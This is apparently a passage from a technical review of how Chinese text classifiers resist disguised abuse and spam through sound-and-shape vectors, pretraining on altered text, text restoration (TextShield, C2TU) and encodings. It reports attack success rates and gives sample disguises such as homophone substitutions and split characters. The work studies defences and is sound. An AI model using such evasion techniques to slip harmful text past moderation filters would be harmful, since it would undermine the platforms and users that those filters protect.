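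This changes the structure of the input, so Sun and colleagues couldn't start from an existing BERT and had to pretrain from scratch on about four billion characters from the web. On TNEWS headlines, the smaller of their two versions scored 58.95%, against 56.94% for a comparable model without the extra vectors. The difference on ChnSentiCorp was only 0.1 points, as both models scored over 95%.

They also pretrained versions of the model without glyphs, pinyin or both on the same data, and tested how well each found names of people, places and other entities in text. The full model's F1 score, which accounts for both missed names and false alarms, was 81.65. The score was 80.13 without glyphs, 80.48 without pinyin and 79.76 without either. Adding just one kind of information to the version with neither raised the score by less than a point, while adding both raised it by nearly two. These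 are small differences on one dataset, but they suggest that sound and shape complement each other.

ChineseBERT is pretrained to predict hidden characters in ordinary writing, not in altered sentences. In ordinary writing, the sound of 樟 is useful mainly for understanding 樟 itself, so pretraining doesn't specifically teach the model that 樟 might replace 障.

### Vectors for sound and shape in RoCBert

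Su and colleagues, most of them at Tencent's WeChat AI, built RoCBert by combining extra vectors like ChineseBERT's with pretraining on altered text. RoCBert's vocabulary includes 14,642 Chinese characters, nearly twice as many as RoChBert's graph.

The model learns a phonetic vector for each letter of the alphabet, and a Chinese character's phonetic vector P is the sum of the vectors for the letters in its pinyin. If a writer types *wei* instead of 微, the vectors for the three letters therefore add up to the vector for 微. A sum ignores order, so *gou* and *guo* get the same vector unless their tones differ. Su and colleagues accept this because Mandarin has so few syllables that the letters alone usually identify one.

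For shape, the program draws each character c as an image I(c) of 32 × 32 pixels and passes it to ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network. The visual vector is

V(c) = LayerNorm(Mᵀ ResNet18(I(c))).

M is a learned matrix, and LayerNorm rescales the result. Su and colleagues keep ResNet18 frozen, so only M can adapt ResNet18's output to Chinese characters. They train M before the main pretraining by pulling the vectors of characters that look alike together and pushing those of other characters apart.

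This training also covers characters split into parts, which RoChBert's graph leaves out. The program adds the vectors of the two parts and moves the sum closer to the vector of the whole character, so 力 plus 口 should be close to 加. In a sentence, 力 and 口 still occupy separate positions, and later layers have to combine them.

### Weighing the vectors by context

RoCBert adds the sound and shape vectors inside the network, at layer 1 of 12 in the smaller version and layer 3 of 48 in the larger. By then, the vector H at each position already includes some information from the surrounding text. If we write each weight as a single number, the formula is

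H′ = (w₁H + w₂P + w₃V) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃),

where w₁ = (a₁·H)(b₁·H), w₂ = (a₂·H)(b₂·P) and w₃ = (a₃·H)(b₃·V).

The model learns the a's and b's during training. All three weights depend on H and therefore on context. Suppose that for 樟 after 智 ("wise") the weights are 1, 3 and 1. Sound then supplies 60% of the new vector, which helps the model connect 智樟 with the insult 智障. For 樟 in 樟树 ("camphor tree"), the weights might be 4, 0.5 and 0.5, so 80% comes from the existing vector and the character keeps its usual meaning. Real weights may not divide into percentages like this, because the formula doesn't keep them positive.

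Su and colleagues argue that combining the vectors before they enter BERT, as ChineseBERT does, prevents the model from giving more weight to whichever is useful in a given sentence. ChineseBERT's later layers can still use context, but they receive the three kinds of information already mixed. StoneSkipping's gate has the same limitation. RoCBert weights the vectors after some context is available, with little extra computation.

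### Pulling altered sentences towards the originals

During the main pretraining, a program produces an altered copy of each sentence. It replaces characters or words with others that are similar in sound, shape or meaning, writes characters in pinyin or splits them into parts, and adds typing errors. On average it changes about 15% of the characters, which Su and colleagues judged to be the most it could change before people had difficulty reading the text.

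RoCBert encodes a sentence s and its altered copy s̃ as two vectors. Pretraining then minimises a contrastive loss, which rewards the model for making these two vectors similar and the vectors of different sentences dissimilar:

L = −log [exp(sim(s, s̃)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(s, sⱼ)/τ)].

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, and the sum runs over the sentences in one batch. The loss falls when s̃ becomes more similar to s or when the other sentences become less similar to it. Su and colleagues set the temperature τ to 0.01, which magnifies small differences in similarity. A sentence with a similarity of 0.90 to s contributes e⁵, or about 148, times as much to the sum as one with a similarity of 0.85, so training concentrates on separating s from the other sentences most similar to it.

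That may partly compensate for a weakness in choosing comparison sentences at random. Such sentences are mostly about different subjects, so a model can tell them apart without relying on small differences, just as a face recognition network learns nothing from easy triplets. A random batch will rarely contain both an insult and a harmless sentence that differs from it by one character.

RoCBert also learns to predict hidden characters, as BERT does, and the two objectives have equal weight. Predicting characters requires the model to represent individual words, which a loss on whole sentences might not. Su and colleagues trained the smaller version for 600,000 steps of about 4,000 sentences each on 64 GPUs. The training data was 2 terabytes of text from Chinese Wikipedia, a news collection and the web.

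### Accuracy under automated attack

To measure robustness, Su and colleagues fine-tuned RoCBert and several other Chinese models on unaltered texts, then attacked them with Argot, which uses methods specific to Chinese to disguise the words that most affect a model's decision. They limited changes to 20% of the text. The table gives accuracy under attack for the smaller version of each model. Besides the two familiar datasets, it includes AFQMC (matching questions with the same meaning), CSL (checking keywords against scientific abstracts), and CMNLI (deciding whether one sentence implies another).

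| Task | BERT | ChineseBERT | RoCBert |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChnSentiCorp | 46.65% | 47.78% | 68.40% |
| TNEWS | 40.18% | 50.27% | 52.21% |
| AFQMC | 51.24% | 52.41% | 62.16% |
| CSL | 52.40% | 53.79% | 63.07% |
| CMNLI | 45.52% | 47.15% | 55.17% |

On ChnSentiCorp, RoCBert's accuracy under attack was 20.6 points higher than ChineseBERT's. Both models classified about 91% of the unaltered reviews correctly, but the attack success rate was 25.2% against RoCBert and 47.5% against ChineseBERT. On TNEWS, the gap was only 1.9 points. ChineseBERT's accuracy under attack was only about seven points below its 57.65% on unaltered headlines, so there was less room for improvement.

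ChineseBERT beat ordinary BERT by only 1.1 to 1.6 points on the other four tasks. Information about sound and shape therefore seems to give limited protection unless pretraining also includes altered text, which fits what Eger and colleagues found in English. On TNEWS, however, ChineseBERT scored ten points higher than BERT, even though its pretraining included no altered sentences. Su and colleagues don't explain this exception.

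RoCBert also outscored ChineseBERT on ChnSentiCorp under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words with similar ones, by 83.11% to 65.73%. On texts altered by Su and colleagues' own program, the scores were 81.62% and 60.07%. That result is weaker evidence because RoCBert was pretrained on sentences altered by the same program. RoCBert's lead was much smaller on posts that real users had disguised, when every model was fine-tuned on such posts.

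### Comparing models with different training

The models in these tests differ in more than how they treat sound and shape. Sun and colleagues' four billion characters would take about 12 gigabytes, so RoCBert may have had over 150 times as much text, depending on how much the text had been cleaned before the 2 terabytes were measured. RoCBert also trained for more steps on larger batches, and it encoded an altered copy of each sentence as well as the original. Its pretraining data included news, which could have helped with headlines and might alone explain a difference as small as the one on TNEWS.

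Extra text is a less likely explanation for the 20-point gap on reviews. Two of the other models, BERT-wwm and MacBERT, scored 44.52% and 44.34% on ChnSentiCorp under Argot, although Sun and colleagues list 0.4 billion tokens (roughly characters) of pretraining text for the first and 5.4 billion for the second. A larger network didn't help either, as the large version of MacBERT fell to 41.83%. Neither comparison reaches the scale of RoCBert's data, though, and Su and colleagues' smaller experiments on identical data are a better guide to what each component contributes.

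Adversarial training was a much stronger competitor. When Su and colleagues added it to the best of the other models for each task, the results were comparable to those of RoCBert without it. They point out that this gave the other models an advantage, since the training texts came from the same attack as the test texts. A developer facing an unknown attack wouldn't have such texts. Adding adversarial training to RoCBert made it more robust still.

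### The cost of pretraining

The main objection to this approach is the cost of pretraining. Few developers of spam filters have 64 graphics processors and 2 terabytes of text. Zhang and colleagues avoid this expense in RoChBert by adding sound and shape to an existing BERT during fine-tuning.

Supporters can reply that the pretraining only has to be done once. WeChatAI's *RoCBert* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face offers the pretrained model, which a developer can load with a few lines of code and fine-tune like any other BERT. Since the sound and shape of characters hardly change, the knowledge should also stay useful for years.

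The reply is convincing if a developer is content with a model from 2022. Developers who want a newer or larger model have to repeat the pretraining, whereas they can reuse a graph with only some fine-tuning. CHANGE is a compromise, since Xiong and colleagues continued pretraining an existing model instead of starting from scratch.

Another option that needs few resources is to put the knowledge into the training text itself. *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports on a competition to train Chinese language models on limited data. The second-place model had only about 26 million parameters. Its developers added automatically generated statements of characters' pinyin and components to the pretraining text, and oversampled these statements, which were few. The pinyin statements mainly improved the model's answers about pronunciation, and the component statements mainly improved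 those about structure.

This method needs no new kind of vector, so a developer could apply it to an existing model. But a model that can answer a question about how 樟 sounds may still fail to use that knowledge to recognise a disguised insult. Even including the pinyin in the input doesn't necessarily help. In *ToxiCloakCN* (2024), doing so lowered accuracy on posts disguised with similar-sounding characters.

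### Models that read text as images

Some more recent models drop the table of characters. *Language Modelling with Pixels* (2022) introduced PIXEL, an English model that reads text as an image cut into small patches. In pretraining it reconstructs hidden patches, much as BERT predicts hidden words. In single runs of each model, PIXEL was more robust than BERT to most kinds of altered spelling, especially lookalike characters in part-of-speech labelling. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) notes that models that read text as individual characters or bytes also do without a fixed vocabulary, but get no information about what the characters look like.

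Reading text as images could help with disguises that a character graph misses, such as replacing 加 with the similar-looking katakana カロ. Developers have since extended the approach to Chinese. *Multilingual Pretraining for Pixel Language Models* (2025) trained one model on English, Hindi, Ukrainian and Chinese. In *MIXAR*, Hu, Tai and colleagues (2026) trained another on eight languages. MIXAR can also generate text, and it lost accuracy more gradually under spelling attacks than models with a conventional vocabulary.

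Chinese needs finer images than English. Hu, Tai and colleagues enlarged the patches from 8 × 8 to 32 × 32 pixels because the smaller ones couldn't capture the strokes. Even then, their 116-million-parameter version averaged 67.1 on topic classification in languages it had trained on, while a comparable text-based model averaged 77.8. They attribute the gap to lost stroke detail in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. A 477-million-parameter version closed the gap, scoring 78.5. *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025) instead draws each word as a separate image rather than cutting one long image at fixed intervals.

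These models are also harder to fine-tune. *Beyond Clean Accuracy* (Tang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared PIXEL with BERT on English tasks. On film reviews, PIXEL reached 85.9% and BERT 92.3%. On a sentence-pair task, a slight increase in the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, cut PIXEL's successful runs from nine out of ten to none, while BERT succeeded every time. When fine-tuning worked, PIXEL lost much less accuracy to typing errors than BERT did, and could overtake it when there were many errors. BERT would still be the better choice for classifying mostly ordinary messages.

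A model that reads only images also gets no direct information about sound. 威 and 微 are both *wēi* but look different, so the model would have to learn from context that one can replace the other. Keeping only the sound has drawbacks too. *What If Chinese Were Latinized?* (2026) compared models pretrained on characters with models pretrained on pinyin, measuring perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model chooses between. Perplexity was 9.14 with characters and at least 10.36 with pinyin, where many different words share a spelling. Still, a model that received just two symbols per syllable, one for its initial sound and one for its approximate tone and length, placed third in the ChineseBabyLM competition.

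## Restoring or standardising the text before classification

AdvGraph and RoCBert protect only the classifiers that developers build around them. A developer can instead put the knowledge of variants into a separate program that changes the text before the classifier receives it. If the program turns 智樟 back into 智障 ("idiot"), any classifier that detects the plain insult will also detect the disguised one.

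### The case for changing the text

Correcting the text before classification works even when the developer can't alter the classifier, for example because it belongs to a commercial service that returns only a label and a score. The corrected text can also go to a keyword filter or a human moderator, neither of which could use a vector.

Restoration also makes good use of what the classifier has already learned from plainly worded insults, because it replaces 樟 with 障 before classification. Fusion and pretraining instead try to make the classifier respond to 樟 as it would to 障.

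People can also check the result. A moderator can see in a log of corrections that the program changed 樟 to 障 in a comment, and can reverse the change. If the commenter appeals, the platform can use the log to explain its decision. If AdvGraph led a classifier to label the same comment abusive, the platform would have to explain how a network combined two vectors. The developer can also update the correction program when users invent a new disguise, without retraining the classifier.

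### Translating disguised text back

In TextShield, Li and colleagues treat restoration as translation from disguised Chinese into ordinary Chinese. The translation model learns from pairs of disguised and ordinary texts, which are easy to produce because a program can disguise an ordinary comment and keep the original as the correct translation.

The program uses the knowledge of variants to make the pairs. It inserts stray characters, writes words in pinyin (sometimes misspelt), splits characters into parts, switches from simplified to traditional forms, and substitutes characters that look or sound alike. Over 98% of the real disguises that Li and colleagues examined fit one of these six types. They made two million pairs for each of two tasks, detecting abuse and detecting pornography. Half the pairs came from DMSC film comments and half from posts collected for the task.

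One LSTM reads the altered text x, and another writes the restored text y one character at a time. Training minimises the average, over all pairs, of

−log p(y | x) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, x),

where y is the original text. Suppose a comment has 40 characters, one of them disguised. If the model gives the right character a probability of 0.99 at the 39 ordinary positions and 0.2 at the disguised one, the loss is about 0.4 + 1.6 = 2.0. The single disguised character accounts for 80% of it, so training concentrates on the disguises once the model has learned to copy everything else. A shortcut that carries the input forward unchanged makes copying easy to learn.

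The output can differ in length from the input, so the model can delete a stray letter or turn 火乍弓单 back into 炸弹 ("bomb"), which a graph linking single characters can't do.

TextShield then gives the classifier three vectors for each character of the restored text. One represents meaning, one comes from an image of the character, and one represents its pinyin. 色情 ("pornography") and its disguised form 涩情 are both spelt *se qing*, so their pinyin vectors are identical. The system either joins the three kinds of vector at the start or processes each with its own network and joins the results.

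Only TextShield's translation step avoids retraining, although Li and colleagues make this claim for TextShield as a whole. The network that processes the images and the networks that combine the vectors are trained together with the classifier. A developer who wants to leave an existing classifier unchanged can therefore use only the translation model.

One of the paper's examples shows how the two parts work together. A comment calls an author an idiot and his novel rubbish, and a classifier rated it 98.3% likely to be toxic. Replacing 智障 ("idiot") with 智樟 and 垃圾 ("rubbish") with 垃极, and adding a stray letter t, made the classifier label the comment normal with 71.3% confidence. The translation model restored 智障 and removed the t but left 垃极, which brought the toxic score to 74.2%. Adding the vectors for sound and shape raised it to 98.2%.

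### TextShield on disguised posts

To test the system, Li and colleagues collected 2,000 abusive and 2,000 pornographic posts in which users had disguised at least one word. The table shows the share of these posts that a small CNN caught with each defence. Pycorrector is an open-source spelling corrector, and TextCorrector is Baidu's commercial one. The sound and shape vectors come from the version with separate networks.

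| Defence | Abuse, one disguise | Abuse, over three | Pornography, one disguise | Pornography, over three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 45.8% | 49.6% | 39.8% |
| Pycorrector | 49.1% | 49.0% | 50.4% | 44.9% |
| TextCorrector | 49.8% | 45.7% | 56.8% | 55.5% |
| Sound and shape vectors | 71.4% | 72.9% | 77.7% | 73.0% |
| Translation | 85.7% | 83.6% | 90.9% | 87.0% |
| Translation and vectors | 92.2% | 90.4% | 94.4% | 91.5% |

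Translation alone helped more than the vectors alone, and combining them did best in every column. But every post in this test was toxic, so a classifier that labelled everything toxic would have scored 100%. Judging these methods therefore also requires their accuracy on ordinary posts.

The translation model was far from perfect at restoring the text itself. Li and colleagues measured its word error rate, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to reach the correct text, divided by the length of that text. Translation reduced the rate from 0.292 to 0.122 for abusive posts and from 0.337 to 0.197 for pornographic posts. Pycorrector increased the rate for both.

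The translation model corrected over 60% of inserted characters but fewer than 20% of sound-alike substitutions in the abusive posts. This may explain why the vectors still added several points, since a sound-alike that the model misses hardly changes a pinyin vector. A classifier also doesn't need perfectly restored text, because one restored insult can be enough to identify a comment as abusive.

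The spelling correctors are a weak comparison for the translation model, which had learned from millions of disguised texts. Pycorrector's method targets lookalike and sound-alike variants as well as ordinary errors, but it relies on a simple model of which characters usually occur together. TextCorrector is a general service for correcting errors of spelling, grammar and fact. Li and colleagues' results therefore support training a corrector on disguised texts, but don't show that a translation model is the best kind of corrector to train.

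They also ran TextBugger against undefended classifiers, then tested the defended classifiers on 1,000 of the altered texts that had succeeded. For abuse detection with the CNN, 74.9% of these texts still succeeded against Pycorrector, 21.9% against translation alone and 8.8% against translation with the vectors. Attackers who could query the whole system succeeded more often.

### Matching disguises to a list of abusive words

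*Breaking the Cloak!* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents C2TU, a method that restores abusive words without training a model. It uses a list of abusive words, a graph of characters that sound alike, and an existing language model.

The graph joins characters with the same pinyin, ignoring tones. It also covers five regional confusions: *n* with *l* (which AdvGraph's rule does not cover), *zh* with *z*, *ch* with *c*, *sh* with *s*, and a final *n* with *ng*. If a character has several pronunciations, one matching pronunciation is enough for an edge.

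The word list contains only original forms. Ma and colleagues removed established disguises, such as 辣鸡 ("spicy chicken") for 垃圾, because the program might otherwise treat a disguise as the word to restore.

C2TU compares every run of characters in a text with the listed words of the same length. A run matches a listed word if each of its characters is identical to the corresponding character of the word or joined to it in the graph. For example, 智樟 matches 智障.

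Many of the matches are wrong. For example, 干净 (*gān jìng*, "clean") matches 杠精 (*gàng jīng*), a word for someone who argues for the sake of it. The graph ignores tones and treats a final *n* and *ng* as interchangeable, so it joins 干 to 杠 and 净 to 精. One-character obscenities produce even more wrong matches because each matches every character with the same sound.

A language model therefore has to decide which matches fit the sentence. C2TU computes

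score(w, l) = log P_w − log P_l,

where P_w and P_l measure how probable the existing word and the listed word are in that context. It makes the replacement only if the score is negative, meaning that the listed word is more probable. The version with BERT hides each of a word's N characters in turn and averages the results:

log P_x = (1/N) Σᵢ log P_BERT(xᵢ | the text with xᵢ hidden).

Suppose a comment reads 这个房间很干净 ("this room is very clean"), and BERT gives 干 and 净 probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. Then log P_w is (−0.51 − 0.11)/2 = −0.31. If 杠精 replaced 干净, the probabilities might be 0.0001 and 0.01, so log P_l would be (−9.21 − 4.61)/2 = −6.91. The score is −0.31 + 6.91 = 6.60, so 干净 stays.

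If someone instead writes 这人就是个干净 ("this person is just a clean"), the wording is odd. BERT might give 干 and 净 probabilities of 0.01 and 0.04, and 杠 and 精 probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5. The average log probabilities are −3.91 and −1.15, which gives a score of −2.76, so C2TU restores 杠精.

Most large language models predict each character only from those before it, so they can't estimate a hidden character from both sides in this way. Ma and colleagues get round this by comparing whole sentences. If X is the original sentence and X′ is the sentence after the replacement, then

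P_w = P(X) / P(rest of the sentence) and P_l = P(X′) / P(rest of the sentence).

The denominators are the same, so subtracting one logarithm from the other cancels them and leaves log P(X) − log P(X′). The model only has to score two complete sentences, and the words after the replacement count as much as those before it.

If a text has several matches, C2TU makes the replacement with the most negative score, recalculates the other scores, and repeats until no replacement would improve the text. Replacing one word at a time helps because each restored word makes the context clearer for the next. When Ma and colleagues made all replacements in a single round, accuracy fell.

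### How well C2TU restores words

Ma and colleagues compared C2TU with two spelling correctors on 4,586 texts from ToxiCloakCN and 10,415 from COLDataset, a collection of Chinese comments about race, gender and region. The first corrector, SCOPE, extends BERT by also training it to predict pronunciation. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned one version of it on disguised abusive texts. The second, Simple-CSC, combines a large language model's probabilities with information about the sound and shape of Chinese characters. They also asked two general language models from 2024, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, to correct the texts.

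The table gives F1 scores. At sentence level, a disguised text counts as restored only if the program recovers every disguised character and changes nothing else.

| Method | ToxiCloakCN, sentences | ToxiCloakCN, characters | COLDataset, sentences | COLDataset, characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching without a filter | 2.77 | 17.31 | 64.00 | 87.41 |
| SCOPE | 6.33 | 2.22 | 9.91 | 7.01 |
| SCOPE, fine-tuned | 26.99 | 11.73 | 59.15 | 35.83 |
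| Simple-CSC | 41.28 | 43.77 | 57.36 | 69.28 |
| GPT-4o | 15.98 | 9.66 | 29.49 | 29.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.21 | 8.56 | 31.99 | 26.84 |
| C2TU with BERT | 58.53 | 65.81 | 82.56 | 90.00 |
| C2TU with a large language model | 70.01 | 75.04 | 88.54 | 93.30 |

The paper's headline improvement of "up to 71%" is the relative gain from 43.77 to 75.04 at character level on ToxiCloakCN, an absolute gain of 31 points.

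Most of C2TU's precision on ToxiCloakCN came from its large language model filter. Without the filter, only 9.74% of its corrections were right, and it wrongly changed 18.74% of all characters. With the filter, 90.41% of corrections were right and wrong changes fell to 0.18% of characters, but the share of disguised characters that C2TU restored also fell, from 77.83% to 64.13%. Even at 0.18%, about one 40-character comment in fourteen would contain a wrong change if the errors were spread evenly.

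A newer language model doesn't necessarily improve the results. Ma and colleagues got their best results with Baichuan2-7B, a model from 2023. Replacing it with the newer Qwen3.5-7B lowered the sentence score on ToxiCloakCN from 70.01 to 66.65. Expanding the graph to nearly 21,000 characters and 4.5 million edges lowered the score only slightly, to 68.44, so a developer doesn't need to tailor the graph to the texts. C2TU also outperformed Simple-CSC when Ma and colleagues used a graph of similar shapes to restore lookalikes.

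However, the test strongly favours C2TU. A program disguised the texts by replacing abusive words with homophones, drawing on essentially the same word lists that C2TU uses. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 received no list of words to look for, which partly explains their low scores. The results show that C2TU can recover known words from a known type of disguise, but not how it would handle new slang. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover split characters or emoji.

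They also measured only how well the text was restored, not whether a classifier then labelled it correctly. In one comment, 省 replaced the second character of 女生 ("girl"), and C2TU restored the word as 女性 ("woman") because 省 can also be read *xǐng*. This counts as a restoration error, but it would rarely change the label. Three people who checked 200 of the restored texts judged that no disguise remained in 89%, compared with 77% for Simple-CSC.

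### Giving variants the same code

Restoring text requires a program to guess which word the writer meant. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) avoids this for English typing errors by giving easily confused words the same code. For example, if "aut" could stand for "at" or "aunt", the program can give all three the same code, so it doesn't have to choose between "at" and "aunt".

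The classifier receives only the codes, so a typing error that leaves the code unchanged can't affect the label. The developer has to train or retrain the classifier on encoded text, but can prepare the codes once and use them for several tasks.

Jones and colleagues start with the 100,000 most frequent English words. The attacker may either insert, delete or substitute one letter in each word or swap two neighbouring letters, but may not change the first or last letter. They link two words if both could produce the same misspelling. The simplest encoding puts words in the same cluster if a chain of links connects them.

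Chains can make the clusters much too large. "At" and "about" have no misspelling in common, but each shares one with "abet", so all three get the same code. "Abet" is rare enough that giving it the same code as other words does little harm, but protecting it is not worth losing the distinction between "at" and "about".

Jones and colleagues therefore balance two aims. Stability means that a word's misspellings should lead to as few different codes as possible, and fidelity means that different words should keep different codes. They choose clusters C to make

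γ Fid(C) + (1 − γ) Stab(C)

as large as possible, where

Stab(C) = −Σ ρ(w) |B(w)| and Fid(C) = −Σ ρ(w) ‖v(w) − μ(w)‖².

Here ρ(w) is the frequency of word w, and B(w) is the set of codes that w and its misspellings can receive. Each word has its own vector v(w), with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere, and μ(w) is the frequency-weighted average of the vectors in w's cluster.

For a cluster of two words with frequencies a and b, the loss of fidelity is 2ab/(a + b). If one word occurs 900 times per million and the other once, the loss is about 2. If both occur 900 times, it is 900. A rare word can therefore share a common word's code with little loss, while merging two common words loses much more. The program starts with every word in its own cluster and repeatedly makes the merger that most improves the total, stopping when no merger would improve it.

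A misspelling outside the vocabulary gets the code of the most frequent word it could have come from. Each cluster has its most common word as its code, so that a pretrained BERT can process the encoded sentence.

When a sentence has few possible encodings, a program can check them all, which allows a guarantee that testing with an attack program can't provide. The four words "the movie was miserable" have 431,842,320 permitted misspellings, and a typical film review has about 10⁹⁷. For 66% of the film reviews in the test, though, all the permitted misspellings of a review had the same encoding, so one run of the classifier checked them all.

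Jones and colleagues averaged their results over six English tasks. The accuracy of an ordinary BERT fell from 86.2% on clean text to 6.6% under a limited attack, and that of BERT with a spelling corrector fell from 78.2% to 35.3%. With the balanced clusters, accuracy was 76.1% on clean text and 71.3% against the worst permitted misspelling, compared with 72.7% and 70.0% for the simple clusters. Smaller clusters improved both numbers here, but when Jones and colleagues gave fidelity more and more weight in a test on film reviews, worst-case accuracy eventually fell again.

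Chinese would make the trade-off harder. AdvGraph's sound rule links *zhang* to *zang*, *zang* to *ang*, *ang* to *an* and *an* to *a*. Many other syllables join the same chain, so grouping all connected characters into clusters would merge a large part of the language. AdvGraph can tolerate such links because it gives neighbouring characters similar vectors instead of making them identical with a shared code.

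### Giving synonyms the same code

*Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* (2019) applies the same idea to synonym attacks such as PWWS. It uses word vectors in which similar words are close together. Ordinary vectors often place opposites such as "good" and "bad" near each other because they occur in similar sentences, so it uses vectors that another program has adjusted to move opposites apart.

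For each word without a code, the program finds up to k neighbours within a distance δ. If any of them already have codes, the word takes the code of the closest neighbour that has one. Otherwise the word becomes its own code. The program then gives the same code to any neighbours that still lack one. The developer trains the classifier on the encoded text as usual. Goyal and colleagues note that this needs no extra training data.

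The clusters leave out synonyms that an attacker can use if k or δ is too small, and include words with different meanings if either is too large. Chains can also form here, giving two words the same code even if they are more than δ apart. Suppose "excellent" and "decent" are given the code of "good", and "acceptable" is then given the code of "decent". "Excellent" and "acceptable" now have the same code. That might not matter when separating favourable reviews from hostile ones, but it would when predicting how many stars a reviewer gave.

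Both encodings ignore context, which is a greater problem for synonyms than for misspellings because two words may be synonyms in only one of their meanings.

### Asking a language model to rewrite the text

Large language models can rewrite the whole text without a list of variants. *Reformulation is All You Need* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to paraphrase a text, summarise it, and translate it into another language and back. An unchanged classifier labels all three versions, and the method uses the majority label, or the summary's label if all three differ.

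Rewriting the text with GPT-4o should preserve its meaning but is unlikely to preserve the particular words or spellings that an attack depends on. The external knowledge is whatever the model learned about misspellings and synonyms from its training data.

The table shows BERT's accuracy on English film reviews. DeepWordBug misspells words, and ATINTER is an earlier program that rewrites altered text. For the last column, Jiang and colleagues trained three copies of GPT-2, a much smaller model, to imitate GPT-4o's rewriting of 10,000 sentences.

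| Text | No defence | ATINTER | GPT-4o | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.70% | 90.97% | 92.06% | 88.81% |
| DeepWordBug | 15.52% | 26.35% | 89.53% | 85.92% |
| PWWS | 12.27% | 24.91% | 81.95% | 76.53% |
| TextBugger | 27.44% | 41.88% | 88.81% | 80.14% |
| TextFooler | 4.69% | 24.19% | 79.06% | 74.01% |

The improvements under attack are large, and most of them remained with GPT-2, so a platform wouldn't have to send its users' messages to an outside company. Both versions did better against misspellings than against the synonym attacks PWWS and TextFooler. This may be partly because nothing in the text shows that a synonym has changed the meaning, so a faithful paraphrase will preserve the change.

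Jiang and colleagues also report that rewriting improved accuracy on unaltered text, but the evidence is very weak. The percentages are consistent with a test sample of 277 reviews, in which case the rise from 91.70% to 92.06% would be one more review classified correctly. On news articles, with a different classifier, accuracy on unaltered text fell from 94.58% to 92.42%. The attacks targeted the classifier without the rewriting step, so the table doesn't show what an attacker could do by querying the classifier and the rewriting step together.

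Rewriting may not work as well for abuse detection. GPT-4o is prompted to make sentences "more neutral and standard in tone", which can leave a film review plainly favourable but may remove an insult. Disguised Chinese is also difficult, since GPT-4o restored few of the texts in Ma and colleagues' tests. If it mistook 智樟 for a person's name, the paraphrase would probably keep the name and lose the insult. Cost is another concern, because every message needs three rewrites and three classifications.

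### When the correction is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that the classifier receives any wrong correction without the original text to compare it with. Jones and colleagues concede that a perfect spelling corrector would preserve more information than their codes, but they point out that real correctors often choose the wrong word, which can lead to the wrong label. Li and colleagues found that even on unaltered posts, spelling correctors lowered accuracy by mistaking some toxic words for errors and replacing them.

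The type of mistake depends on the method. C2TU replaces words only with abusive ones, so its wrong corrections tend to make harmless comments look abusive. A general spelling corrector can also hide abuse by changing an insult into an ordinary word. TextShield's sound and shape vectors offer little protection against wrong translations, because the system computes them from the translated text. If the translation model replaces 智樟 with an unrelated word, the pinyin vectors represent that word too.

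Keeping the original text would help. CHANGE appends possible corrections to the text instead of replacing anything, but the developer then has to train the classifier to use them. A simpler option is to run an unchanged classifier on both the original and corrected text and flag the comment if either looks abusive. That would stop a wrong correction from hiding an insult, but not from creating one, so a moderator would still need to check comments that the classifier flagged only in the corrected version. Ma and colleagues recommend human review of everything that C2TU flags.

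Correcting fewer texts also limits the damage. *The Best Defense is Attack* (Yang and Li, 2023) trains a detector for altered English text together with the classifier and repairs only the texts it flags. The detector wrongly flags about 2% of ordinary texts. To repair a flagged text, the system treats the classifier's label as wrong and uses PWWS to find synonyms that change it. It produces three repaired versions and takes the label of the one most similar to the others.

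Yang and Li report that this repairs 92% to 99% of the altered texts that the detector correctly identifies. In a task with two categories, though, changing the label always means switching to the other one. This corrects the label if the attack fooled the classifier, but makes it wrong if the classifier had labelled the flagged text correctly.

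## What the added knowledge costs on ordinary text

Because most messages are ordinary, even a small drop in accuracy on them matters. On a platform with ten million comments a day, losing one percentage point means 100,000 more mistakes daily. Li and colleagues report that AdvGraph has no "negative impact" on legitimate text. Zhang and colleagues say that RoChBert works "without sacrificing accuracy on benign texts", and Su and colleagues make almost the same claim for RoCBert. The published figures support these claims much better for sentiment and news classification than for inference tasks, where the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another.

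The table gives clean accuracy in per cent. RoCBert has no undefended version, so its baseline is the best of five other Chinese models on each task. The TextShield rows are for the version that combines translation with separate networks for sound and shape, and the Robust Encodings rows are for the version with balanced clusters.

| Defence | Classifier | Test | Without | With | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
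| AdvGraph | CNN | SpamAds | 92.8 | 92.8 | 0.0 |
| AdvGraph | CNN | DMSC | 87.4 | 87.2 | −0.2 |
| AdvGraph | LSTM | SpamAds | 89.3 | 91.4 | +2.1 |
| AdvGraph | LSTM | DMSC | 85.1 | 86.4 | +1.3 |
| RoChBert (TextBugger texts) | BERT | ChnSentiCorp | 95.33 | 95.83 | +0.50 |
| RoChBert (TextBugger texts) | BERT | DMSC | 93.02 | 92.75 | −0.27 |
| RoChBert (TextBugger texts) | BERT | THUCNews | 98.07 | 98.00 | −0.07 |
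| RoChBert (TextBugger texts) | BERT | OCNLI | 71.57 | 67.34 | −4.23 |
| RoChBert (PWWS texts) | BERT | OCNLI | 71.57 | 67.76 | −3.81 |
| RoChBert (random texts) | BERT | OCNLI | 71.57 | 70.25 | −1.32 |
| RoCBert | – | ChnSentiCorp | 91.33 | 91.45 | +0.12 |
| RoCBert | – | TNEWS | 57.65 | 58.64 | +0.99 |
| RoCBert | – | AFQMC | 75.42 | 75.48 | +0.06 |
| RoCBert | – | CSL | 82.70 | 83.83 | +1.13 |
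| RoCBert | – | CMNLI | 82.22 | 81.27 | −0.95 |
| TextShield | CNN | Abuse | 88 | 88 | 0 |
| TextShield | CNN | Pornography | 90 | 89 | −1 |
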